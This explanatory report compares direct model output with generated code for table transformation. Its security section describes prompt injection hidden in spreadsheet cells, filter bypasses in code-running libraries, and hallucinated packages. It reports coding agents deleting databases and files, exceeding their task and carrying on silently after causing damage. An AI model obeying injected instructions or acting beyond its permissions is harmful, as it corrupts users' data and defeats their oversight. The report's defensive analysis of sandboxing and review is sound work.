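- The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could solve, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because the researchers didn't consider them typical of the work people delegate. Every task requires some understanding of the text.

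For the third reason, the test measures the effect of offering tools, not of using code. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for only a tenth of its edits, so most of its work with tools was still direct output. The two models that used code most lost about 3 points, while the two that used it least lost 8 or 9. Using code may have reduced the loss, but the models that used it most were also the strongest, which could also explain the difference.

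Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says the simplified harness doesn't represent production systems. The tests also predate GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4.

The benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program can do entirely, such as the supplier job. The result matters more for files that mix regular entries with free text, where switching on a code tool may not be enough to prevent errors and the user may have to tell the model which parts to change with code.

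### Always, never or sometimes using code

Gao, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding*, came closer to isolating the effect of code. They had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer questions from WikiTableQuestions and judge statements from TabFact. The models always used Python, never used it, or decided for themselves at each step. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

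| | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | TabFact, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always code | 71.0 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Never code | 70.8 | 73.3 | 84.3 | 89.5 |
| Model chooses | 73.9 | 76.3 | 87.0 | 92.2 |

Always using code made almost no difference to accuracy, but letting the model choose between code and direct output added about 3 percentage points. The paper's sample for such comparisons is 500 questions, so 3 points is about 15 questions.

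Two methods with equal scores can fail on different questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both methods solve 66, only code solves 7, only direct answers solve 7, and neither solves the other 20. Each method then scores 73%, but a model that always picked the right method for each question would score 80%. These numbers are invented, since the paper doesn't report how much the failures overlap. The model could also combine the methods by running code for one step and reasoning in words about the next.

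In a second comparison in the same paper, Gao and colleagues added code to ordinary step-by-step prompting. Three models gained 1.4 to 3.1 points on WikiTableQuestions. On TabFact, one of them gained 2.8 points and the other two lost 0.5 and 1.7.

They also built a system that learns rules from its own mistakes. One example they give is a rule to reason about dates instead of processing them with Python when the formats are inconsistent. That makes sense for a question that depends on three or four dates. For a column of 20,000 dates, reasoning about each one would mean returning to direct output, so a program with a check for each format is the better choice.

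### Normalising a table by code or by hand

To normalise a table here means to give each column one format and one data type before anyone queries it. This is a real table transformation, and two systems do it in opposite ways. NormTab, from 2024, has a language model write out the normalised table. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramTab*, published in July 2026, had the model write Python for this step. Their system answers a question as follows:

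1. Software ranks the table's rows by their similarity to the question and keeps the top ten as a sample.
2. The model uses the sample to choose the relevant columns.
3. It writes Python code that normalises these columns and can add new ones. A column of American football results such as "w 27-20" could gain a separate column for wins and losses.
4. It breaks the question into parts and writes an SQL query, which runs on the normalised table.
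5. It reads the query's result and answers the question.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProgramTab answered 70.3% of WikiTableQuestions correctly and NormTab 61.2%. On TabFact, the scores were 85.9% and 68.9%.

The systems differ in more than the normalising step, so these gaps don't measure the benefit of code. When Guo and colleagues removed that step from ProgramTab, it still scored 81.6% on TabFact, 12.7 points more than NormTab. Most of the 17-point gap there must therefore come from other parts of the system. On WikiTableQuestions, removing the step lowered the score by 10.9 points to 59.4%, slightly below NormTab. Normalising by code was clearly better there than not normalising at all, but Guo and colleagues did not test a version of ProgramTab in which the model wrote out the normalised table.

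ProgramTab lost little accuracy on long tables. On WikiTableQuestions tables of more than 4,000 tokens, it scored 68.0%, 2.3 points below its overall result. The learning system by Gao, Chen and Sun, which puts the whole table in the prompt, fell from 82.1% on tables under 2,000 tokens to 66.7% on those of 4,000 or more, even though it used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and could run code.

The ten sample rows are a weak point for anyone who wants to keep the normalised table, because software picks them for similarity to one question rather than for variety of format. In a review of 100 failures from each benchmark, wrong Python code and wrong SQL were the main source of errors, especially on WikiTableQuestions.

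### Financial spreadsheets without code

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about spreadsheets by reading them, without running code. Its 24 files contain invented data and use the layouts of eight real spreadsheets from private equity funds. They have features that also make programs fail, such as headings that span two lines, empty columns and rows that only name the next fund. Each model received a file as comma-separated text and one question about it.

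The best of ten model configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy depended strongly on the type of question:

| Type of question | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a single fact | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Filter | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Find a total, average or maximum | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Count | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sort | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Calculate a median ratio | 19.6% | 33.3% |

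Once a table is clean, each of these operations takes a line or two of pandas. The scoring was fairly lenient, accepting numbers within 5% of the correct value.

Accuracy fell with file size, even though every file fitted easily into the context windows of current models. On the largest file, which had 152 companies and about 44,000 to 63,000 tokens depending on the tokenizer, average accuracy was 48.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% on that file, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning on, fell to 55%.

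Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 57.7% to 80.4%. This gain exceeds the difference between ProgramTab and NormTab, so comparing two methods can easily lead to the wrong conclusion if one is allowed more reasoning than the other.

Ravnik and colleagues suggest having a model extract the values and a program do the calculations. For 100 companies and 15 columns, extracting one cell per call would take 1,500 calls and cost about $100, while extracting one row per call would take about 100 calls. They did not test either version, or a program that opens the Excel file itself.

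### Writing transformation programs

MMTU has six kinds of transformation task. Xing and colleagues sort them by whether they add a column or change the whole table. The scores are for GPT-5-Chat, a version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Add a column by a rule, from a few example values | 50.1% |
| Add a column that requires knowledge, such as capitals for countries | 65.0% |
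| Predict the formula a user wants in a spreadsheet cell | 8.1% |
| Write a program that turns a given table into another given table | 63.0% |
| Write a program for a target table known only by its schema | 24.2% |
| Turn an irregular table into a regular one | 50.0% |

Reasoning helped with the three column tasks, where GPT-5 scored 69.4%, 71.1% and 17.0%. GPT-5 had the best result over all 25 kinds of task, at 69.6%. These scores are from 2025, so current models probably do better.

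In the two program tasks with a specified target, GPT-5-Chat scored 63.0% when given the finished table and 24.2% when given only the schema. The gap suggests that the specification matters, but the tables came from different collections, and the second set may be harder. For a similar reason, the higher score for knowledge than for rules doesn't mean that models are better at supplying facts than at writing programs.

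In one failure, the model chose the right operation for a column of baseball seasons but miscounted the columns and applied it to the fifth instead of the sixth. Referring to the column by name would have avoided the error.

A simpler test confirmed that models have trouble locating a column in a wide table. GPT-4o found 81% of the values around row 50 and column 5, but only 43% of those around row 5 and column 50. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 92% on the benchmark's version of this task.

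### Code applied to altered or incomplete data

All eight models in Shi, Liu and colleagues' *TrustDABench* (August 2026) could run Python in a sandbox, so the benchmark can't show whether code is better than direct output. It does show which problems remain when code is available.

In one half of the test, the researchers changed a table without changing the answer to the question about it, for example by reshaping it, converting the units or splitting the data across several sheets. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly with the original table. Claude Sonnet 5 got 9.1% of the altered versions wrong on average, GPT-5.5 13.2% and the small Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.0%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

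Reordering the rows did little harm. Every model had the most trouble with added rows whose labels clearly marked them as not part of the data. The supplier program would likewise treat a row called "TOTAL" as another product.

In the other half, the researchers made the question unanswerable, so the correct response was to refuse or ask for clarification. A clear refusal earned one point, and pointing out the problem but answering anyway earned half a point. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 24.2 out of 100. Across all models, the average was 16.5 when data were missing and 0.5 when data were contradictory.

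Shi and colleagues found that the models tended to move on once their code ran. Suppose the supplier's file has two columns headed "2025-03" with different amounts. When pandas reads the file, it renames the second "2025-03.1", and the supplier program treats it as another month unless someone has added the column-name check.

### One prompt or several steps

The older paper *Transform Table to Database Using Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and Wu, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could convert 23 source tables, most of them with synthetic patient records, into standard databases. Both of its methods used code. The one called "Direct" succeeded in 14.35% of attempts, but it asked for all the SQL in a single prompt, so the result is not evidence against having a model write the values itself.

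The better method, which scored 54.78%, divided the work into steps. The model first selected the target tables and checked whether the source had the data for each. It then wrote a separate query for each table and could correct errors up to ten times. Ordinary software created the keys that link the tables, because the model had often got them wrong. The success rate for the patient table rose from 0% to 100%.

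The single prompt did better on one table. The source contained a list of calendar dates, and the target database had no suitable place for them, so the right response was to convert nothing. The single prompt did this in all ten runs, while the method with several steps failed every time because it tried to fit the dates into tables about orders.

### What the designs can attribute to code

Of the studies in the table below, only Gao, Chen and Sun's kept the model, questions and scoring the same and changed little apart from the use of code. It found a difference of at most 0.2 points, on questions with short answers. DELEGATE-52 required complete documents as output, but its scores with tools combine results from code and from files the model wrote directly. None of the studies had one model produce the same large table by both methods, so they don't show how much more accurate code is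 for a job like the supplier's. The case for code in such a job depends on the copying experiments and on a program taking its values from the file.

| Study | Task | Size | Model | Direct score | Code score | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | 20 reversible edits | 2,000–5,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | Access to tools in a basic harness |
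| Gao and colleagues | WikiTableQuestions | Mostly short tables | GPT-4o | 73.3 | 73.1 | Use of code |
| Gao and colleagues | TabFact | Mostly short tables | GPT-4o | 89.5 | 89.3 | Use of code |
| Guo and colleagues | WikiTableQuestions after normalising | Mostly short tables | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.2 (NormTab) | 70.3 (ProgramTab) | Two different systems |
| Guo and colleagues | TabFact after normalising | Mostly short tables | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.9 (NormTab) | 85.9 (ProgramTab) | Two different systems |
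| Ravnik and colleagues | Questions about financial spreadsheets | About 22–152 companies | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4 | – | No test with code |
| Xing and colleagues | Program from a source and a target table | Under 750 tokens | GPT-5-Chat | – | 63.0 | No test of direct output |
| Shi and colleagues | Questions about altered tables | Up to 133,464 rows | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 90.9 of previously correct answers kept | No test of direct output |
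| Huang and colleagues | Table to database | 23 source tables | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 14.4 in one prompt, 54.8 in steps | Division into steps, with debugging |

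## Security risks of running generated code, and how they are contained

A mistake in generated code takes effect as soon as the code runs, whereas a mistake in a table the model writes directly has no effect until somebody uses the wrong value. A Python program normally has the same permissions as the person who starts it, so a transformation program could read that person's other documents and saved passwords, delete files or contact a server. The supplier program does none of this, but nothing in Python prevents it. Harmful code can result from the model's own mistakes or from people who manage to influence what it writes.

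### Overwritten and deleted files

One wrong file name is enough to lose data. The supplier program saves its result as `supplier_2025_long.csv`. If the model had used the source file's name instead, pandas would have overwritten the source without warning. Without a backup, nobody could have recovered the amounts that the program misread.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among those with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully undo the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened. People choose which accidents to report, so these figures show the kinds of harm that occur but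 don't measure how often they happen.

Some of the accidents caused by coding agents are large. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported that another agent deleted the files because it mishandled junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another.

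A sensible request can also lead to damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content on a second run. One agent prevented duplication by emptying the source file after copying it. Across 150 tasks, agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did what the user asked in 95% of cases, but they did so without causing the harm being tested for in only 37%. The researchers had selected tasks on which earlier agents caused harm, so the rate of harm in ordinary work is probably much lower. A request for a program that is safe to run twice should therefore state that the source file must stay unchanged.

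Agents also go beyond their task when nobody has set limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code did this in 17.1% of scenarios without a declaration of consent, and in none of the same scenarios when the declaration was included. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks.

### Instructions hidden in table cells

A model receives the user's request and the data as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction that someone has placed in a cell. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) points out that the text can be invisible to a person, for example white on a white background. *StruPhantom* (2025) tested such attacks on agents that read CSV, Excel and other structured files, and found that some agents resisted much better than others.

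*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers built a benchmark from 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The number confirms that the problem is widespread, but it leaves out failed attacks, so it can't be used to work out how often attacks succeed.

When a model writes a program, only the cells it sees can influence the code. A random sample of 50 of the supplier file's 20,000 rows has a 0.25% chance of including any particular row. Choosing rows by format removes this protection. A profile that lists the rarest patterns, as recommended for finding decimal commas, would always include a sentence in a column of amounts, because that format is rare. Cells can also reach the model through error messages, because pandas quotes the value that `to_numeric` couldn't convert.

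The profile can hide the wording by replacing letters as well as digits:

```python
shape = (cells.str.replace(r"\d", "9", regex=True)
              .str.replace(r"[^\W\d_]", "a", regex=True))
print(shape.value_counts())
```

Masking letters with "a" turns the amount "on request" into "aa aaaaaaa". The model can still detect that the column contains text, but it can't identify "a/a" as "n/a", so the user has to supply the known markers for missing values.

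A large table doesn't necessarily offer protection when an agent looks up records as it works. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) found no consistent relationship between database size and the number of attempts an attack needed.

Once the program is finished, no model reads the cells, so text in them can't act as an instruction to one. If the supplier's 2026 file contained a hidden instruction among the amounts, the program would try to convert it to a number and stop. The risk returns if someone asks a model to repair the program and passes on the error message, which may contain the hidden instruction.

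### Flaws in libraries that run generated code

Some libraries, such as PandasAI, take a question about a table, have a model write code to answer it, and run that code immediately. Anyone with access to PandasAI's chat prompt could make it run arbitrary Python, according to *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws. PandasAI had restricted which modules the code could import, but researchers at NVIDIA got around the restrictions.

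Repairing the flaw took several attempts. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* dates the first public report to April 2023. The maintainers released a fix in July 2024 after NVIDIA reported further problems, but NVIDIA showed in November 2024 that attackers could still bypass it. PandasAI has since added security settings and an optional sandbox.

Other libraries have had the same trouble with filters. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes how attackers could bypass an earlier fix in LangChain's PALChain, which is based on the PAL method for word problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) records a way around the next fix. Langroid's developers added a filter to its table agent after the flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). Attackers could bypass that filter too until version 0.59.32, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25481*, an entry in the US government's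 vulnerability database.

OSV's *GHSA-2xxc-73fv-36f7* (2023) records that LlamaIndex's tool for querying tables allowed arbitrary code execution. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024) reported that attackers could evade a check on generated code. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) then reported a similar weakness in LlamaIndex's experimental package, even though code there could import only a short list of libraries. The documentation for LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* now warns against using the tool in production "without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines".

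Default settings can matter as much as filters. Langflow's CSV agent always switched on an option that permits dangerous code, a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. LangChain's experimental package once gave access to Python without requiring developers to opt in, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024).

The danger is greatest for a public website that runs generated code on its own server, because strangers can type the requests that produce the code. An analyst who works alone on a trusted file is much less exposed. But if the file comes from outside, its author may be able to influence the code too.

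### Invented package names

Python programs often need packages, which are libraries that anyone can publish in a public registry. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish harmful code under it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist.

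Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references, about the same as the commercial models two years earlier. Every model invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, and 3.9% to 5.9% of the Python answers contained one. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several providers.

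Registration is uncommon so far. Of the 2,282 package names the models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

The questions covered programming in general, but the supplier program needs only pandas, so a model is probably less likely to invent a package for it. The risk increases when an agent revises code until it runs, because it may try to install a missing package.

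Retrieving information before writing the code makes models less likely to invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval reduced the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small. Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have registered the invented name. Installing a package can also run its code, so the damage may occur before the transformation starts. It is safer for a person to install a few known packages in advance and block the program from installing more.

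### Programs that use too much memory or time

A program can overload a computer without any attacker. Suppose the company has a second table with the quantity sold for each product and month, and the program joins it to the amounts by month alone. Each of the 20,000 January amounts then matches all 20,000 January quantities. Over twelve months, the result has

12 × 20,000² = 4.8 billion rows.

With five columns of 8 bytes each, this comes to 192 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The correct join has 240,000 rows and needs about 10 megabytes.

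In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents wasted resources in up to 35.17% of coding tasks and 14.5% of file management tasks. These are maximums from software work, so the rate for table programs may be quite different.

### Running the program in a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage whatever the cause. This command runs the supplier program in Docker, a system that isolates software in containers:

```
docker run --rm --network none --memory 4g \
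  -v "$PWD/input:/input:ro" -v "$PWD/output:/output" \
  table-tools timeout 300 python /input/transform.py
```

`--network none` cuts off the network, so the program can't send data out or download packages. `--memory 4g` limits it to 4 gigabytes of memory, and `timeout 300` stops it after five minutes. The `ro` (read-only) setting lets the program read the `input` folder but not change it. The program saves the new table in `output`. `table-tools` stands for software that a person has prepared, here Python and pandas.

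The container leaves several risks open:

- The program can still write wrong amounts, including amounts that a hidden instruction told the model to change.
- It can fill the disk through the output folder, since the command sets no limit on file size.
- If it hits the time limit while saving, it may leave half a table behind. Comparing the row counts would reveal this.
- Containers share the core of the operating system with the computer, so a flaw there could let a program out. A virtual machine gives stronger isolation.
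- If the program prints data and an agent passes the printed text to a model outside the sandbox, the data leave the computer despite the blocked network.

People also switch sandboxes off. Zhong and colleagues identified 41 reports of sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too permissive within their limits. Some agents offer to repeat a blocked command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough may disable the protection altogether. A sandbox interferes less with a table program than with general software development because a table program usually needs just one input folder and one output folder.

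For agents that need to edit existing files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it. The user still has to recognise a bad change before accepting it.

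### Restricting the code

A list of allowed libraries prevents some accidents and reduces the number of packages a person has to check. But pandas can read and write files, so allowing only pandas doesn't confine a program to one table. The system in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) therefore combines such a list with a sandbox that has no access to files, the operating system or the network. NVIDIA also concludes that filters are a useful extra layer but that containing the code requires isolation.

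A stricter protection is to limit the model to a fixed set of operations, such as `wide_to_long`, instead of letting it write arbitrary code. If none of the operations can delete a file or open a website, the model can't do either. A filter for Python code, by contrast, has to recognise every harmful expression in a large language. The operations still need careful programming, because harmful code could get through in any parameter that the software runs as code.

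Restricting a model to fixed tools can reduce its accuracy. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) compared models answering questions about tables by writing Python with models answering them by calling tools from a fixed set of 100. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy on easy questions was 98.8% with Python and 97.3% with tools. On hard questions, which often took more than 15 tool calls, it was 94.0% with Python and 69.6% with tools.

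The comparison favours Python somewhat, because K and colleagues kept only questions on which several generated Python programs agreed. Each of their tools also performed only a small step, such as computing one mean. Reshaping the supplier file takes three larger operations, so the loss there would probably be smaller. QuIeTT's mix of operators and Python avoids some of the loss but still needs a sandbox for the Python.

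### Review by a person

A person can read the supplier program in a few minutes and check which files it opens, which packages it imports and whether it deletes anything or uses the network. They can also look for rules about individual products, which a general transformation should not contain. The company can then store the approved version and run it on later files without reviewing it again.

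Review works less well when an agent asks for approval at every step. Zhong and colleagues describe how users tire of the requests and either approve everything or turn the requests off. Review also can't replace the sandbox, because a command can do more than its text suggests. For example, a line that imports a package looks the same whether or not the package is harmful.

### How direct output compares

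With direct output, no code runs, so a model without other tools can't delete the source file, install a package or use up the computer's memory. But the model reads every cell, so an instruction hidden anywhere in the table reaches it.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn documents such as vendor offers and inspection notes into structured records. They made 3,000 attempts to manipulate the results, and 65.1% succeeded. When the manipulative instruction was inside the document, the rate was 57.0%. It ranged from 89.7% for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. Instructions to falsify a value worked best, succeeding in 45% of trials with Claude Sonnet and in every trial with GPT-4o. Most of these models are small or old, so current ones may resist better.

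When a model writes out the table directly, a falsified amount is one number among 240,000 and easy to miss. To falsify the same amount through the supplier program, the model would have to write a rule for that product, which a reviewer could notice among a few lines of code. A change to a general rule, such as how to treat missing values, would look less suspicious.

Hybrid systems have the risks of both running generated code and having a model read the data. When a program sends product descriptions to a model one at a time, an instruction in a description can still influence the category the model assigns. If the program accepts only the 40 categories in the catalogue, the worst result at that step is a wrong category.

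### How much of the table stays private

When a model outputs the transformed table directly, the whole table goes to the model's provider, unless the model runs on the user's own computer. Having the model write a program instead can avoid this, but only if the program runs on the user's computer. In a chat product with a code interpreter, the user normally uploads the complete file to the provider's sandbox, so the provider still receives every row even though most rows stay out of the model's context.

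If the program runs locally, the provider sees the request, the profile and the sample rows. The fifty sample rows are real records, even though they make up only 0.25% of the supplier file. From a table of patients, they could contain fifty names and diagnoses. The user can send invented rows in the same formats instead, but these will lack any problem the user doesn't know about.

A profile can also reveal individual records. The maximum of a salary column is somebody's salary, a job title that occurs once may identify its holder, and the average of a one-person group is that person's value. Leaving out small groups and exact extremes helps, but it makes rare errors harder to find. Showing values as patterns, with their letters and digits replaced, is a reasonable compromise for most columns.

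More values leak to the model while it corrects its program. An error message can contain a cell's value, and a list of differences from the development set shows both the source values and the correct ones. K and colleagues limited these leaks by storing intermediate tables in local files and giving the model only the file names. They also removed tools that returned individual rows and cut error messages to 500 characters. But 500 characters can still hold about five rows of the supplier file, and the model may see a different message after each attempt. Software can instead return only the type of error and the pattern of the value, such as "could not convert: aa aaaaaaa". If data must not leave the building at all, running the model locally is safer, as K and colleagues advise.
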